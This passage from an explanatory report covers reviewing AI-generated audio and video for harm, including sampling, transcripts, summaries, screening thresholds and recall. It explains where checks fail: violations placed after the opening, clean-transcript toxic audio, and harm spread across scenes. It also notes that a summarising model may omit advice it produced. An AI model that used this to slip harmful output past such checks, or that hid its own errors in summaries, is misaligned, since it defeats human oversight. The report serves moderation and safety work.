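A team using windows finds almost ten times as many cases of continuous harm, such as a cloned voice that speaks throughout. For brief harm, the two approaches are about equal, because with windows the team opens nearly ten times as many harmful recordings but misses the harm in most of them. Windows are much worse for distributed harm, because the chance of playing part of both passages, such as the mention of a heart medicine and the dangerous advice that follows, is only about 1% per recording.

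Sampling is more likely to catch repeated harm than a single brief instance, but less likely to catch it than continuous harm. If the recording contained ten separate slurs of five seconds each, the twelve windows would have about a 69% chance of overlapping at least one.

A company that finds no harm in the windows it samples also has to adjust the rule of three, because r in the formula must include the chance that a window overlapped the harm at all. If reviewers play twelve windows from each of 3,000 one-hour recordings and recognise 80% of the brief harms those windows overlap, their overall recall is about 9%. Finding no harm then shows only that brief harm occurs in fewer than about 1.1% of recordings. If the same reviewers had played every recording in full, the limit would have been 0.125%.

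### Why the opening is a poor choice

Reviewers who play only the opening of each recording, which is the easiest part to check, will miss any harm that comes later, however many recordings they open. An assistant might start giving bad advice only after a long conversation, and an uploader who knows that reviewers watch the first minute can put the violation later. Checking any other fixed position has the same weakness. Choosing positions at random gives every part of the recording some chance of being played.

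The surgery experiment described earlier also tested how well the opening of a video represents the rest. Kelly and colleagues had crowd workers rate the first minute of each of the 56 operations at normal speed, then compared these ratings with earlier ones based on roughly 15 minutes of surgery. They split the surgeons at the median score. Eleven of the 28 surgeons rated in the upper half based on the longer video fell into the lower half based on the first minute, and eleven others moved the other way.

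Of the 56 videos, 22 changed groups; random scores would have moved about 28. With so few videos, this result is statistically hard to distinguish from chance. It is more striking because the videos came from the top and bottom of a larger collection, which should have made them easy to tell apart.

However, the opening minute may not fully explain why surgeons changed groups. Scores in that collection were close together, so small disagreements between raters could have moved many surgeons across the cutoff. Kelly and colleagues didn't have a second group rate the full videos again, which would have shown how many surgeons change groups when the footage stays the same. They suspect that a surgeon's skill varies from minute to minute, which is plausible, but this comparison can't establish it.

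*Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* also showed its experienced surgeons only the opening of each simulated operation, the first five minutes. The researchers thought this might have made accurate rating harder. They mention an earlier study in which experienced surgeons agreed with each other after seeing only the first part of a procedure. But such agreement isn't good evidence that the opening is enough, because raters who see only the opening will all miss any mistake that comes later.

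### Lessons from observing animals

Researchers who study animal behaviour have long sampled moments because they can't record everything. *A simulated comparison of behavioural observation sampling methods* (Brereton, Tuke and Fernandez, 2022) compared two common techniques with a continuous record. In *pinpoint sampling*, the observer notes whether a behaviour is happening at set instants, such as every 50 seconds. In *one-zero sampling*, the observer notes whether it happened at any time during each interval.

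In one simulation, the behaviour took up 3.3% of the time. Pinpoint checks every 50 seconds gave nearly the right figure on average, and 95% of the estimates lay between zero and about 7%. One-zero sampling with 50-second intervals gave 100%, because every interval contained the behaviour at least once.

Reviewers who mark each window as harmful or harmless are doing one-zero sampling, and their results depend on the window length. In the one-hour recording with a five-second harm, an average of 0.28% of five-second windows would contain some of the harm, compared with 0.97% of 30-second windows. If a company switched from five-second to 30-second windows, its rate of harmful windows could more than triple with no change in the recordings. A company comparing two models should use the same window length for both.

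Pinpoint sampling avoids this bias, but its estimates vary widely when the behaviour is rare. In simulations of a behaviour that took up 0.3% of the time, checks every 500 seconds gave estimates from zero to about 12.5%. The average estimate was close to the true value, but the estimate from a single session could be far off. Brereton and colleagues consider the method suitable for rare events if researchers collect a lot of data. They suggest one-zero sampling may still be more useful for something important, brief and very rare, since pinpoint checks would probably miss it.

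Agreement between observers isn't a reliable sign of accuracy here either. According to *Simulation Theory Applied to Direct Systematic Observation*, it can result from the recording procedure itself. Two reviewers who play the same windows and both find a recording harmless have shown only that they judge those windows alike. If the second reviewer plays different windows, they cover more of the recording but have fewer chances to compare their judgements.

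### Judging a single recording

Sampling works well for estimating how common harm is, comparing two versions of a model, or noticing when a problem becomes more frequent. It is much less useful for deciding whether a particular recording is safe. Suppose 1% of one-hour recordings contain a five-second harm, and a reviewer plays twelve random 30-second windows from one of them and finds nothing wrong. The probability that this recording is harmful falls only from 1% to 0.89%. To bring it down to 0.1%, the reviewer would have to play about 90% of the recording.

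Checking a sample can still protect people from harmful recordings that no reviewer has played, if the company fixes the cause of the problems found in the sample. If reviewers find dangerous medical advice in 1% of sampled sessions, the company can retrain the model or stop it from answering medical questions, which affects every later session. This doesn't help with recordings already in circulation, and it works only for harm common enough to turn up in the sample.

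When missing a single case would be serious, it is safer to check everything. A camera plan for Fisheries New Zealand called for reviewing every fishing event for protected species such as Māui dolphins, but only about 10% of footage to verify catch reports. Full review is hard to sustain on a large scale, however. *The value add of cameras*, an article from the fishing industry body Seafood New Zealand, reports that cameras recorded more than 37,000 fishing events between July 2024 and June 2025. The regulator reviewed about 27% of the footage, concentrating on high-risk areas and trips involving protected species, with some random checks.

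## Reading transcripts and looking at still frames instead

Playing a few sections of a recording gives a reviewer the full sound of those sections. Transcripts, storyboards and summaries cover the whole recording but leave out much of its content. The time they save depends mostly on how much of them the reviewer skips.

### How a recording becomes something to skim

Speech recognition systems turn sound into text using both the speech sounds they detect and learned patterns of which words tend to follow each other. Most can timestamp each word, so a reader can jump from a sentence to the moment it was spoken. A further step, *diarisation*, estimates who said what, and it makes more mistakes when several people share a microphone. The transcript leaves out the tone, the voice, the music and the picture.

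Transcribing recordings takes little computing time. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 speech recognition systems, including one that transcribes long recordings 418 times faster than they play. At that rate, a single graphics processor could transcribe 10,000 twenty-minute sessions in about eight hours.

A *storyboard* reduces a video to still frames, much as a transcript reduces speech to text. Software keeps one frame every few seconds, or one per scene, and drops the sound and movement. A shortened version of the video keeps the sound and movement, but only for selected passages. FastPerson, a tool described in *AI-Guided Learning*, makes a short summary video of a lecture and lists its segments with thumbnails and text. Viewers can watch the summary for the parts they understand and the original for the rest.

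A written summary is the shortest of these aids. A model writes it from the transcript, the frames or the whole video, so it can repeat earlier errors and introduce new ones. Suppose the transcript preserves 90% of harmful statements, the summary includes 80% of those, and the reviewer notices 90% of the ones included. The reviewer then catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of the harmful statements.

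### Reading every word saves about a third of the time

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute. A person speaking at 150 words per minute says 3,000 words in twenty minutes. Reading the transcript takes about 12.6 minutes, as long as playing the recording at about 1.6x speed. For a synthetic voice that speaks at 190 words per minute, the equivalent playback speed is only 1.25x.

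The table applies these rates to the 10,000 voice sessions from the cost example, with 150 spoken words per minute and 10 seconds of overhead per session.

| Method | Words taken in per session | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Play everything at 1x | 3,000 | 3,361 |
| Play everything at 2x | 3,000 | 1,694 |
| Read the whole transcript | 3,000 | 2,129 |
| Read a tenth of the transcript | 300 | 238 |
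| Read a 150-word summary | 150 | 133 |

Reading a full transcript takes longer than listening to the recording at 2x. *A Lingering Question Addressed* compared reading and listening directly and found that people's reading rate is very similar to their most efficient listening rate. A reviewer who wants every word may therefore do just as well listening at a moderately faster speed, and would also hear the voice.

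Brysbaert found no evidence that readers have several "gears", apart from the difference between reading and scanning. Scanning and searching save the most time. Searching a transcript for a list of drug names takes seconds and finds every passage that contains one. It can't find drugs that aren't on the list or names that the software misspelled.

### What speech recognition gets wrong

The standard measure is the *word error rate*:

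**Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N**

S is the number of words the software replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number spoken. In March 2026, the lowest average error rate in Srivastav and colleagues' comparison was 5.4% on short English clips and 7.3% on long recordings. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) reports that the lowest rate on the leaderboard was about 4.4% by November. At 7.3%, the transcript of a 3,000-word session contains about 220 errors.

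Most of those errors don't matter, but the measure counts them the same as the ones that do. Harrington and colleagues give the example of someone who says "I was at home". Transcribing this as "I was home" or as "I was not at home" counts as one error in four words, though only the second reverses the meaning.

A variant of OpenAI's Whisper transcribed five-minute recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, each wearing his own microphone in a quiet room. It made 1,341 errors, or about 10% of the transcripts, and 59% of the errors were replaced words. About half of the replacements made no sense in context, so a reader can at least notice them. Someone who finds "good monkey" in a conversation about Sikh culture will probably replay the passage and hear "Gurmukhi", the name of a script.

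The more dangerous replacements fit the sentence, sound like the original and change the meaning, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". They made up 26.5% of all replacements, or roughly three per minute of speech. Many changed the meaning only slightly, but nothing in the text prompts a reader to check any of them.

At one point, the software also dropped eleven seconds of speech, about 50 words. The researchers couldn't make out the words in 69 places. The software produced text for 57 of these and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap. A company could catch some of these omissions by using other software to find stretches that contain a voice but no text.

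People asked to correct a transcript often miss errors. In a pilot study that Harrington and colleagues cite, fewer than half of the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns, although the audio was clear. The researchers, who had extensive phonetic training, also missed several errors in their first rounds of checking. Reading a transcript can influence what a listener hears, so a reviewer with doubts about a passage should play it before looking at the text again.

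### Sentences nobody said

Speech recognition software can also write fluent text when nobody is speaking. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested Whisper large-v3 on audio without speech. It produced words for 62% of 42 silent clips, 97% of 600 music clips and 90% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. In an earlier experiment cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), 40.3% of non-speech inputs produced text, so the rate depends heavily on the clips.

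Inventions are much rarer when people are talking. Harrington and colleagues found only one possible case in just over an hour of speech, a fifteen-word utterance that the software wrote twice. Zolkepli describes a 2024 study of more than 13,000 clips, in which about 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. 38% of these inventions were harmful in themselves, for example because they described violence. Many of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that can cause long pauses, and longer pauses were associated with more inventions.

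If a transcript contains an invented threat, the reviewer has to replay the moment to avoid a wrong verdict. Deleted speech is worse for recall, and some attempts to prevent invented text cause it. One Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on non-speech audio, wrote words for only 17% of the silent clips, but it recovered just 41% of spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the original large-v3. Zolkepli got better results by also training on clips in which synthetic voices say the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". The best of these models wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 83% of spoken phrases. Companies choosing a system for safety review should therefore ask how much real speech it deletes, as well as how often it invents text.

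### Speakers the software understands less well

Speech recognition makes more errors for some speakers than for others. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites a 2020 test in which five commercial systems made roughly twice as many errors for speakers of African American English, even on matching phrases.

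Better software has not reliably closed these gaps between accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, comparing a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the most errors in each set. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. The typical gap is smaller, since these figures are for the accents with the most errors.

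Mojarad and Tang's own experiment suggests that a search for a word in a transcript could fail even when the overall error rate looks acceptable. When speakers shortened the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test", transcription errors increased mainly on that word, with little effect on the rest of the sentence. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but the effect of shortening didn't consistently shrink.

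An assistant that speaks in a mainstream accent is probably easy to transcribe, so most transcription errors in voice sessions are likely to be in the caller's words. In the earlier example of the heart medicine and the dangerous remedy, the caller names the medicine. Transcription software has trouble with proper nouns, even common ones. The software in Harrington's study got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16. If the software gets the medicine's name wrong, even a reader who studies every word of the transcript will see nothing wrong with the remedy.

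Developers can avoid part of this problem when their system generates speech from text, because they already have the script. They still need speech recognition to check that the voice followed it.

### Harm that the words don't carry

Even a perfect transcript omits harm in the voice or the background. *ToxicTone* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured part of this loss with 52,062 short clips of Mandarin speech. An automatic detector that used only the transcripts caught 59% of the toxic clips. Adding a measure of vocal emotion raised that to 70%, with precision unchanged at 56%. Emotion alone caught only 41%, so it is more useful as a supplement to the transcript.

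The gain of 11 percentage points is probably an underestimate for harm in general, because Luo and colleagues chose clips to label by running a text classifier over the transcripts and keeping mostly clips with high toxicity scores. This method would rarely have selected clips with polite words and a threatening tone.

*Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection with the opposite bias. Of its 16,232 toxic clips, 6,728 (41%) were toxic only because of how they sounded. To make many of these, the researchers had a language model write harmless sentences and synthetic character voices perform them. The toxic categories also include sarcasm and horror, which many platforms allow. The 41% therefore doesn't estimate how often such harm occurs, but the method shows how easily someone with a speech generator could produce harmful audio with a clean transcript.

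A model may not use the audio it is given. In Ba and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, received the audio. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 43% for spotting harmful words and 20% for spotting harmful delivery. Newer models may do better.

Both studies tested software, and people reading a transcript might infer more from the context. But they can't tell from the text that "have a safe drive home" was said in a menacing tone, or that the voice belongs to a real politician. A reviewer who knows the real voice could catch most clones by listening to one ten-second clip from each of the 10,000 sessions, which would add only about 28 hours.

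### What still frames miss

If software keeps one frame every T seconds, the chance that a kept frame shows an event lasting d seconds is d/T, up to a maximum of 1. Keeping a frame every ten seconds gives a 20% chance of catching a two-second violent shot. Catching every such shot requires a frame every two seconds, or 300 for a ten-minute video. Keeping one frame per scene catches a short shot if the software detects the cuts on either side of it, but not an object that appears briefly in the middle of a long take.

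When a model chooses the frames, the overview is better but may hide more. *VideoTrail* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension of the same name that divides a video into segments and gives each a title, a summary and a frame. The extension picks frames that match the title and summary, and crops cluttered ones to the most important area. Selecting and cropping frames this way could remove the kind of background detail that viewers of the staged security footage overlooked.

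Using a transcript to answer a question about the images, or frames to answer one about the speech, can also mislead people. In a test of *VideoDiff* (2025), a tool for comparing versions of a video, two people searched the transcript for an object, but some of the videos mentioned it without showing it. Three people who dragged the playhead along the timeline missed an object that appeared only briefly. People took an average of 38 seconds per question with VideoDiff and 74 seconds with an ordinary player and transcript.

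Yeh and colleagues had 16 people answer four questions about each of two 35-minute videos, using VideoTrail for one and YouTube with all its features for the other. With VideoTrail, accuracy was about 12 percentage points higher and people finished about 50 seconds sooner. Questions that required comparing two parts of a video took just as long with VideoTrail as with YouTube, though people answered them more accurately. These times don't include processing the video, which takes about seven minutes for a 30-minute video.

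These participants knew what they were looking for, and the researchers had checked that they could find it. A safety reviewer often doesn't know what the harm is, or whether there is any. An overview can still reveal a large surprise, though its titles are less likely to mention a single slur. One participant exploring a video that seemed light-hearted learned from VideoTrail that it was about a plane crash.

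### Judging from a summary

*VIBE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared people who watched videos with people who read only a model's summary. The table gives the results for two of the three sets of clips. People answered one question about each long clip and four about each short one. The times include answering the questions.

| What people used | Long clips (4–8 minutes) | Short clips (2–10 seconds) |
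|---|---|---|
| The video | 74% correct, 202 seconds | 83% correct, 49 seconds |
| An ordinary summary | 46% correct, 87 seconds | 77% correct, 79 seconds |
| The summary that best matched the video | 59% correct, 72 seconds | 80% correct, 81 seconds |
| The summary most useful for the question | 65% correct, 66 seconds | 85% correct, 137 seconds |

For short clips, reading took longer than watching. For long clips, an ordinary summary cut the time by more than half but raised the share of wrong answers from 26% to 54%. This comparison may understate how much accuracy the summaries lose, because the people who watched the long clips must often have skipped or sped up parts of them. They spent an average of 202 seconds on each clip, and the shortest lasted 221 seconds.

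Most reviewers cannot match the result in the last row, because choosing the most useful summary required knowing the right answer. The 59% in the third row is more realistic.

Summaries did better in the third set, where people had to identify the research field of a recorded talk from twelve options. Viewers got 24% right, while people who read an ordinary summary got 28% right in a quarter of the time. Summaries convey a recording's main topic well, but safety review often depends on one sentence that has little to do with that topic.

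### Omissions and links

A reader can question a strange word in a transcript, but a summary can omit a statement without any sign that it is missing. For example, "The assistant discussed the caller's health and suggested ways to sleep better" may be a fair account of a twenty-minute session, but it gives the reader no reason to check the seventeenth minute, where the assistant recommended a dangerous remedy. The omission is more likely if the same model gave the advice and wrote the summary, because a model that treated the remedy as harmless once may do so again.

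People may also check only the summary. Harrington and colleagues say this can happen with Justice Transcribe, a British government system that transcribes and summarises probation meetings. The published figures on it cover the number of meetings and the estimated time saved, but not accuracy.

A summary can link each statement to the moment it describes, which fixes several faults. A reviewer who follows the link can discover that a quotation is invented, that the caller said it rather than the assistant, or that the speaker was joking. Participants in Yeh and colleagues' study liked being able to jump from a description to the video, and one who distrusted AI summaries accepted these because they pointed to parts of the original.

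But the links lead only to things the summary mentions, so a reviewer who follows all of them can check whether its statements are accurate but not whether it left anything out.

VideoTrail reduces the problem by dividing the whole timeline into segments, so no stretch of the video is left out entirely. A reader can open any segment to see finer ones, but harm inside a segment can still go unmentioned. It also helps to ask for something narrower, such as a list of every medicine, dose and remedy with its time. In the example, that list would put the heart medicine and the remedy next to each other, which a general summary is unlikely to do. Narrower requests work only for kinds of harm that someone has thought to ask about.

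To find what a summary leaves out, reviewers can play random clips from the parts it skips, or the company can plant recordings with known harm and count how often the summary mentions it. The second test should count harm missing from the transcript separately from harm missing only from the summary, since better speech recognition won't help if the transcript includes the dangerous sentence but the model leaves it out of the summary.

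## Automatic screening before a person looks

Without automatic screening, reviewers must open every recording, even if they use transcripts or still frames. With it, a model scores the recordings and people play only the ones it flags. This can cut the number of recordings to review about fiftyfold, which saves far more time than faster playback. But if the model gives a harmful recording a low score, no reviewer will play it and catch the mistake.

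### From upload to verdict

Screening usually begins with a search for known material. Software computes a short fingerprint of each file, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of files that people have verified as illegal or banned. With *perceptual* hashes, a resized or recompressed copy still matches because its hash is nearly the same as the original's.

Hash matching cannot identify a newly generated video, because the video has no match in any database. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that matching therefore works alongside classifiers, which estimate whether an unfamiliar image might show child sexual abuse. Video generators can still use matching on files that users upload. Runway, a company that makes video models, checks all uploads with both methods, according to *Moderation in Real Time*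 (McDowell, 2026). Matching can also stop copies of a generated video once a reviewer confirms that it is harmful.

The next step is to pick frames, because a one-minute clip at 24 frames per second contains 1,440 of them. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening system at ByteDance that takes evenly spaced frames up to a fixed maximum. If the maximum were, say, 32 frames, the gaps would be about two seconds in a one-minute clip and 19 seconds in a ten-minute video, so the system can miss longer events in longer videos.

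ByteDance's model then writes a caption of up to 150 words about what the frames show. In the company's own test, these captions mentioned 54.3% of the events that made videos break its rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, mentioned 55.1% but cost 19 times as much. GPT-4.1 mentioned 36.1%, partly because general-purpose models sometimes refuse to describe harmful material. The filter may still catch an event that the caption omits, because it also uses on-screen text, titles and the output of smaller models built for particular policies.

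For sound, software usually transcribes the speech and runs a text classifier on the transcript. Separate classifiers can detect gunshots, screams or a threatening tone. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists video frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts among the material checked automatically. Speech recognition errors carry over into checks on transcripts, which also can't detect a cloned voice reading harmless words.

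Software then combines the scores and compares the result with a threshold. ByteDance's filter feeds its captions and other signals into one network, which scores each video separately for each policy, and each policy has its own threshold. A company can also set two thresholds for the same policy, for example by blocking everything that scores above 0.95, passing everything below 0.3 and sending the rest to a person.

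The right thresholds depend on how bad each kind of error would be. OpenAI used stricter ones for Sora's public feed and for users who might be under 18. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* described human review as focused on the highest-impact harms. Some categories always need human review. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI offers its free classifier for child sexual abuse images only to organisations that can review flagged material and report it to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

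Large platforms often run two models in sequence to save compute. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a design for platforms that receive hundreds of millions of videos a day, in which a lightweight model discards low-risk videos and a more capable one examines the rest. The second model can't recover harmful videos that the first discarded, so overall recall is the product of the two stages' recall. If each stage catches 95% of the harmful videos it receives, together they catch about 90%.

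### Why the highest frame score ignores order

A simple way to score a video is to score each frame separately and keep the highest result:

**Video score = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)**

This works well for brief harm, because one violent frame is enough to raise the score however long the video is. An average would dilute that frame's score. If a two-second shot in a one-minute clip scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the average is only 0.03.

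Scoring a video by its highest-scoring frame ignores the order of the frames. Suppose a repair video shows someone switching off the power and then opening an electrical panel, and the two frames score 0.1 and 0.3. If the person in another video opens the panel first, with the power still on, the same frames appear in reverse order and the video's score is again 0.3, so no threshold can separate the dangerous video from the safe one. Averaging the frame scores has the same problem.

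Taking the maximum also misses harm that comes only from combining the picture and the words. In the earlier example of household chemicals, the picture might score 0.2 and the words "now add the second one" might score 0.1. The maximum is 0.2, the same as if the voice had been talking about the weather.

Longer videos are more likely to be flagged by mistake, because every extra frame is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless frame independently had a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, screening would flag about 6% of harmless videos with 60 frames and 45% of those with 600. The real increase is smaller because neighbouring frames look alike, but a threshold that works for short clips may still flag too many long ones.

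A model that receives all the frames in order, together with the sound, has the information it needs to avoid these mistakes, but it may still fail to make the connection.

### A million clips through the funnel

Suppose a company has one million one-minute clips, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. Its screening model flags 90% of the harmful clips and 2% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then play each flagged clip once at normal speed and recognise 85% of the harmful ones.

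The model flags 20,880 clips, of which 900 are harmful and 19,980 are harmless. Playing them takes 348 hours, compared with 16,667 hours for the whole collection. Reviewers catch 765 of the 1,000 harmful clips. If they played the whole collection with the same 85% recall, they would catch 850, so screening misses 85 more harmful clips but saves more than 16,300 hours. If they spent the 348 hours on clips chosen at random, they would catch about 18.

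Of the 235 harmful clips that get through, 100 never reach a person, and reviewers play the other 135 without recognising the harm. In this example, improving the reviewing would help more than improving the screening. Raising reviewers' recall to 95% would catch 90 more clips, while raising the model's recall to 95% would catch about 43 more and probably add false alarms.

Only 4.3% of the flagged clips are harmful, so reviewers spend most of their time on false alarms. Still, harmful clips are 43 times as common in their queue as in the whole collection. That may help reviewers catch them, since viewers in the baggage-screening experiment missed fewer targets when targets were more common.

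A lower threshold catches more harm but adds false alarms. The figures in the table are estimates from signal detection formulas, assuming that the model's sensitivity stays the same (a d′ of about 3.3) as the threshold moves.

| Harmful clips flagged | Harmless clips flagged | Hours of playing | Harmful clips caught | Harmful clips no person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6% | 119 | 680 | 200 |
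| 90% | 2% | 348 | 765 | 100 |
| 95% | 4.5% | 773 | 808 | 50 |
| 99% | 15.6% | 2,622 | 842 | 10 |

Raising the share of harmful clips caught from 80% to 90% takes about three hours of playback for each extra clip caught, while raising it from 95% to 99% takes about 54 hours. A company might reasonably accept that much reviewing for videos that could get someone killed but not for mild insults, which is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each policy.

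A better model can reduce the review work without losing recall. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new image classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. The same improvement would reduce the playing time in the million-clip example from 348 hours to 181.

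### What published recall figures leave out

OpenAI tested Sora's checks on videos generated from thousands of adversarial prompts. Depending on the category, the checks blocked between 95.1% (violence and gore) and 99.7% (self-harm) of the harmful videos, and passed between 94.6% and 99.1% of the harmless ones. OpenAI has since shut Sora down, according to PhotoWorkout's *Runway and NVIDIA Demonstrate AI Video Generation in Real Time*.

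Even these rates would produce many wrongful blocks if harm were rare. At the rates for violence, a system screening the million clips would block 951 harmful clips and 29,970 harmless ones, so only 3% of its blocks would be correct. The share of correct blocks would probably be higher in practice, because prompts written to test the system's limits are likely to produce harmless videos that are unusually hard to classify.

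ByteDance's filter caught 78.2% of violations at a threshold where 65% of its flags were correct. To match that precision in the million-clip example, the model could flag only about 0.04% of harmless clips. Reviewers would have 20 hours of clips to play, but they would never see 218 harmful ones. A company whose reviewers could play 348 hours of clips should choose a lower threshold. High precision makes more sense when flags trigger automatic penalties than when a person reviews them.

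Yang and colleagues also tested the filter on previously missed violations, and it caught only 59.8% of them, or 33.3% without the captions. In a simulation that weighted missed violations by views, the new system as a whole lowered leakage from 0.255% to 0.146%. Weighting by views suits a platform better than an AI developer checking private outputs, because a dangerous answer may reach only one person.

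An average can also hide large differences between groups of people. OpenAI published results for its child abuse classifier by the estimated race of the people in the images. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the classifier's main signal flagged 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups, so its miss rate was 2.5 to 4 times as high for images tagged as Black. They note that other developers of such classifiers publish no comparable figures, so nobody can tell whether those tools do better. These results are for still images, but a video system that scores frames could easily have the same weakness.

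Precision is similarly hard to compare across companies. At fal, an early tester of OpenAI's classifier, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The screening could be equally good at both companies, since fal counted only the most confident flags and a reviewer may confirm a violation without banning anyone.

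### Looking for harm that nobody flagged

The screening model missed 100 harmful clips, which are among the 979,120 it did not flag, or about one in 9,800. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, a perfect reviewer would have to play about 29,000 unflagged clips chosen at random. That would take 483 hours, longer than reviewing everything the model flagged. A reviewer with 85% recall would need to play about 34,000 clips, which would take 567 hours.

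Clips that scored just below the threshold are a better place to look. Suppose half of the missed clips are among the 2% of unflagged clips with the highest scores. Harm would then be about 25 times as common there as among unflagged clips overall, and a perfect reviewer would need to play only about 1,200 clips, or 20 hours. But this method finds only near misses, so an audit should also include some clips chosen without regard to score, as in the prevalence samples described earlier.

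User reports can reveal harm at low cost, but they don't show how much of it there is. Runway has people review user reports and appeals against suspensions. Appeals reveal wrongful suspensions, and reports reveal violations that someone saw and objected to. Neither will reveal a harmful video that its creator wanted and kept private.

The company can plant known harmful clips to test the screening model as well as the reviewers. Scoring them takes almost no human time, so the test can include thousands. If the flagged ones go on to reviewers, the company can also measure the recall of the whole process, which in the example is 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%. But planted clips represent only the kinds of harm that someone thought to include, whereas a random audit can find new ones.

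A few new cases can be enough to improve screening. Yang and colleagues used fewer than 50 examples to train a detector for a trend of dangerous behaviour at school, and it caught 86.7% of such videos at 65% precision. For each new video, their system also retrieves the three most similar cases from a library of about 100,000 past violations and gives them to a second model as examples. This raised recall on previously missed violations from 51.1% to 53.6% but lowered precision from 85.4% to 78.3%, which is a poor trade unless the additional violations it catches are serious.

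### When every part looks harmless

The clearest evidence on distributed harm comes from *Distributed Implicit Harm* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which covers harm that emerges across successive scenes or from picture and sound together.

Such videos are hard to collect because keyword searches and frame classifiers don't find them, so Wang and colleagues generated most of theirs. One AI agent planned a video, a second checked that each part was harmless, and a third checked that the whole was harmful. A fourth agent turned the plan into instructions for a video generator, and a fifth wrote an explanation of the harm. People checked the results and discarded 4.75%, leaving 9,725 videos. Of these, 6,742 tested connections across scenes and 2,983 tested picture and sound. The process also produced harmless videos on the same sensitive themes, to test for false alarms.

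Twenty people took part in a study of 144 videos, including some real ones from social media. One group watched the full videos, while the other saw only the separate parts in shuffled order. Everyone judged whether the material contained anything harmful.

| Harmful videos | Called harmful when shown in full | Called harmful when shown in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Harm across scenes | 96% | 2.5% |
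| Harm across picture and sound | 98% | 4.4% |
| Real videos from social media | 94% | 6.3% |

People called parts of harmless videos harmful (2.5% to 5% of the time) about as often as parts of harmful ones, so the parts barely helped them tell the two apart. Reviewers who play a few isolated windows, or look at frames without the sound, are in much the same position as the participants who were given only parts. The figures for full viewing are probably too optimistic for everyday review, because participants watched a small set in which harm was far more common than in a normal queue.

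Wang and colleagues also tested more than 30 AI models, and all of them detected less than 45% of the harmful videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on harm across scenes, detecting 44.3% with a written safety policy and 17.9% without it. With the policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 20.7% to 38.3%, and GPT-5.4 from 11.2% to 14.5%. Among models given the policy, Gemini 3 Flash did best on harm across picture and sound, detecting 38.9%. These models rarely raised false alarms, passing at least 97% of the harmless videos.

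The comparison with people is not quite fair to the models, because people only had to answer yes or no, while a model got credit only if Gemini 3 Flash judged both its verdict and its reasoning to be right. In screening, a flagged video goes to a person even if the model's explanation is bad, so the models' recall for this purpose may be higher than these figures.

The models' main difficulty seems to be connecting the parts. Giving three of them 64 frames instead of eight changed their results by at most 1.7 percentage points, and raising the resolution beyond a modest level made no measurable difference. The videos were short, though, and eight frames from a ten-minute recording could easily miss one of the parts.

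The models did somewhat better when prompted to list the parts, consider how they relate and then judge the whole. Training helped much more. Wang and colleagues trained five sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 on explanations of how the harm arose, then rewarded correct reasoning and verdicts. Detection rose by more than 60 percentage points in the strongest models, with no increase in false alarms.

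To check whether the models had only learned to recognise the style of the generated videos, Wang and colleagues collected 178 harmful and 122 harmless videos from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. No untrained model detected more than 40% of the harmful ones, and training raised detection sharply on these videos too. So the weakness isn't limited to generated videos, and developers can probably reduce a good part of it.

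None of this shows that screening misses most harmful videos. Wang and colleagues chose videos whose parts each look harmless, which makes them unusually hard to detect, and they didn't estimate how common such videos are. The developers of the leading models have since released newer ones, which may do better.

But even a small number of these videos could matter. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 harmful clips in the million-clip example are of this kind, and the screening model flags 40 of them. If it also flags 860 of the other 900, its overall recall is 90%, but 60 of the 100 harmful clips it misses contain distributed harm. Reviewers might have recognised most of those 60 if they had played them in full. A company should therefore measure recall on distributed harm separately, and whoever audits unflagged clips should play them in full, with sound.

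### Screening while the video is still being made

Most video generators finish a clip before the user sees it, which leaves time to check the whole clip. Runway is preparing models that stream video as they generate it, so users see each moment before anyone can check the whole clip. In September 2026, McDowell described a system that Runway has designed and tested for these models.

The system first checks the user's prompt. While the video plays, it sends frames to a fast classifier and stops the stream if one breaks the rules. Each check takes less than half a second on average. Half a second is 12 frames at 24 frames per second, the rate that Runway's *Research Papers* page gives for its interactive model GWM Worlds 2. In Runway's tests, the prompt check stopped the worst material, but borderline prompts sometimes produced glimpses of banned content, such as nudity, before the stream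 stopped.

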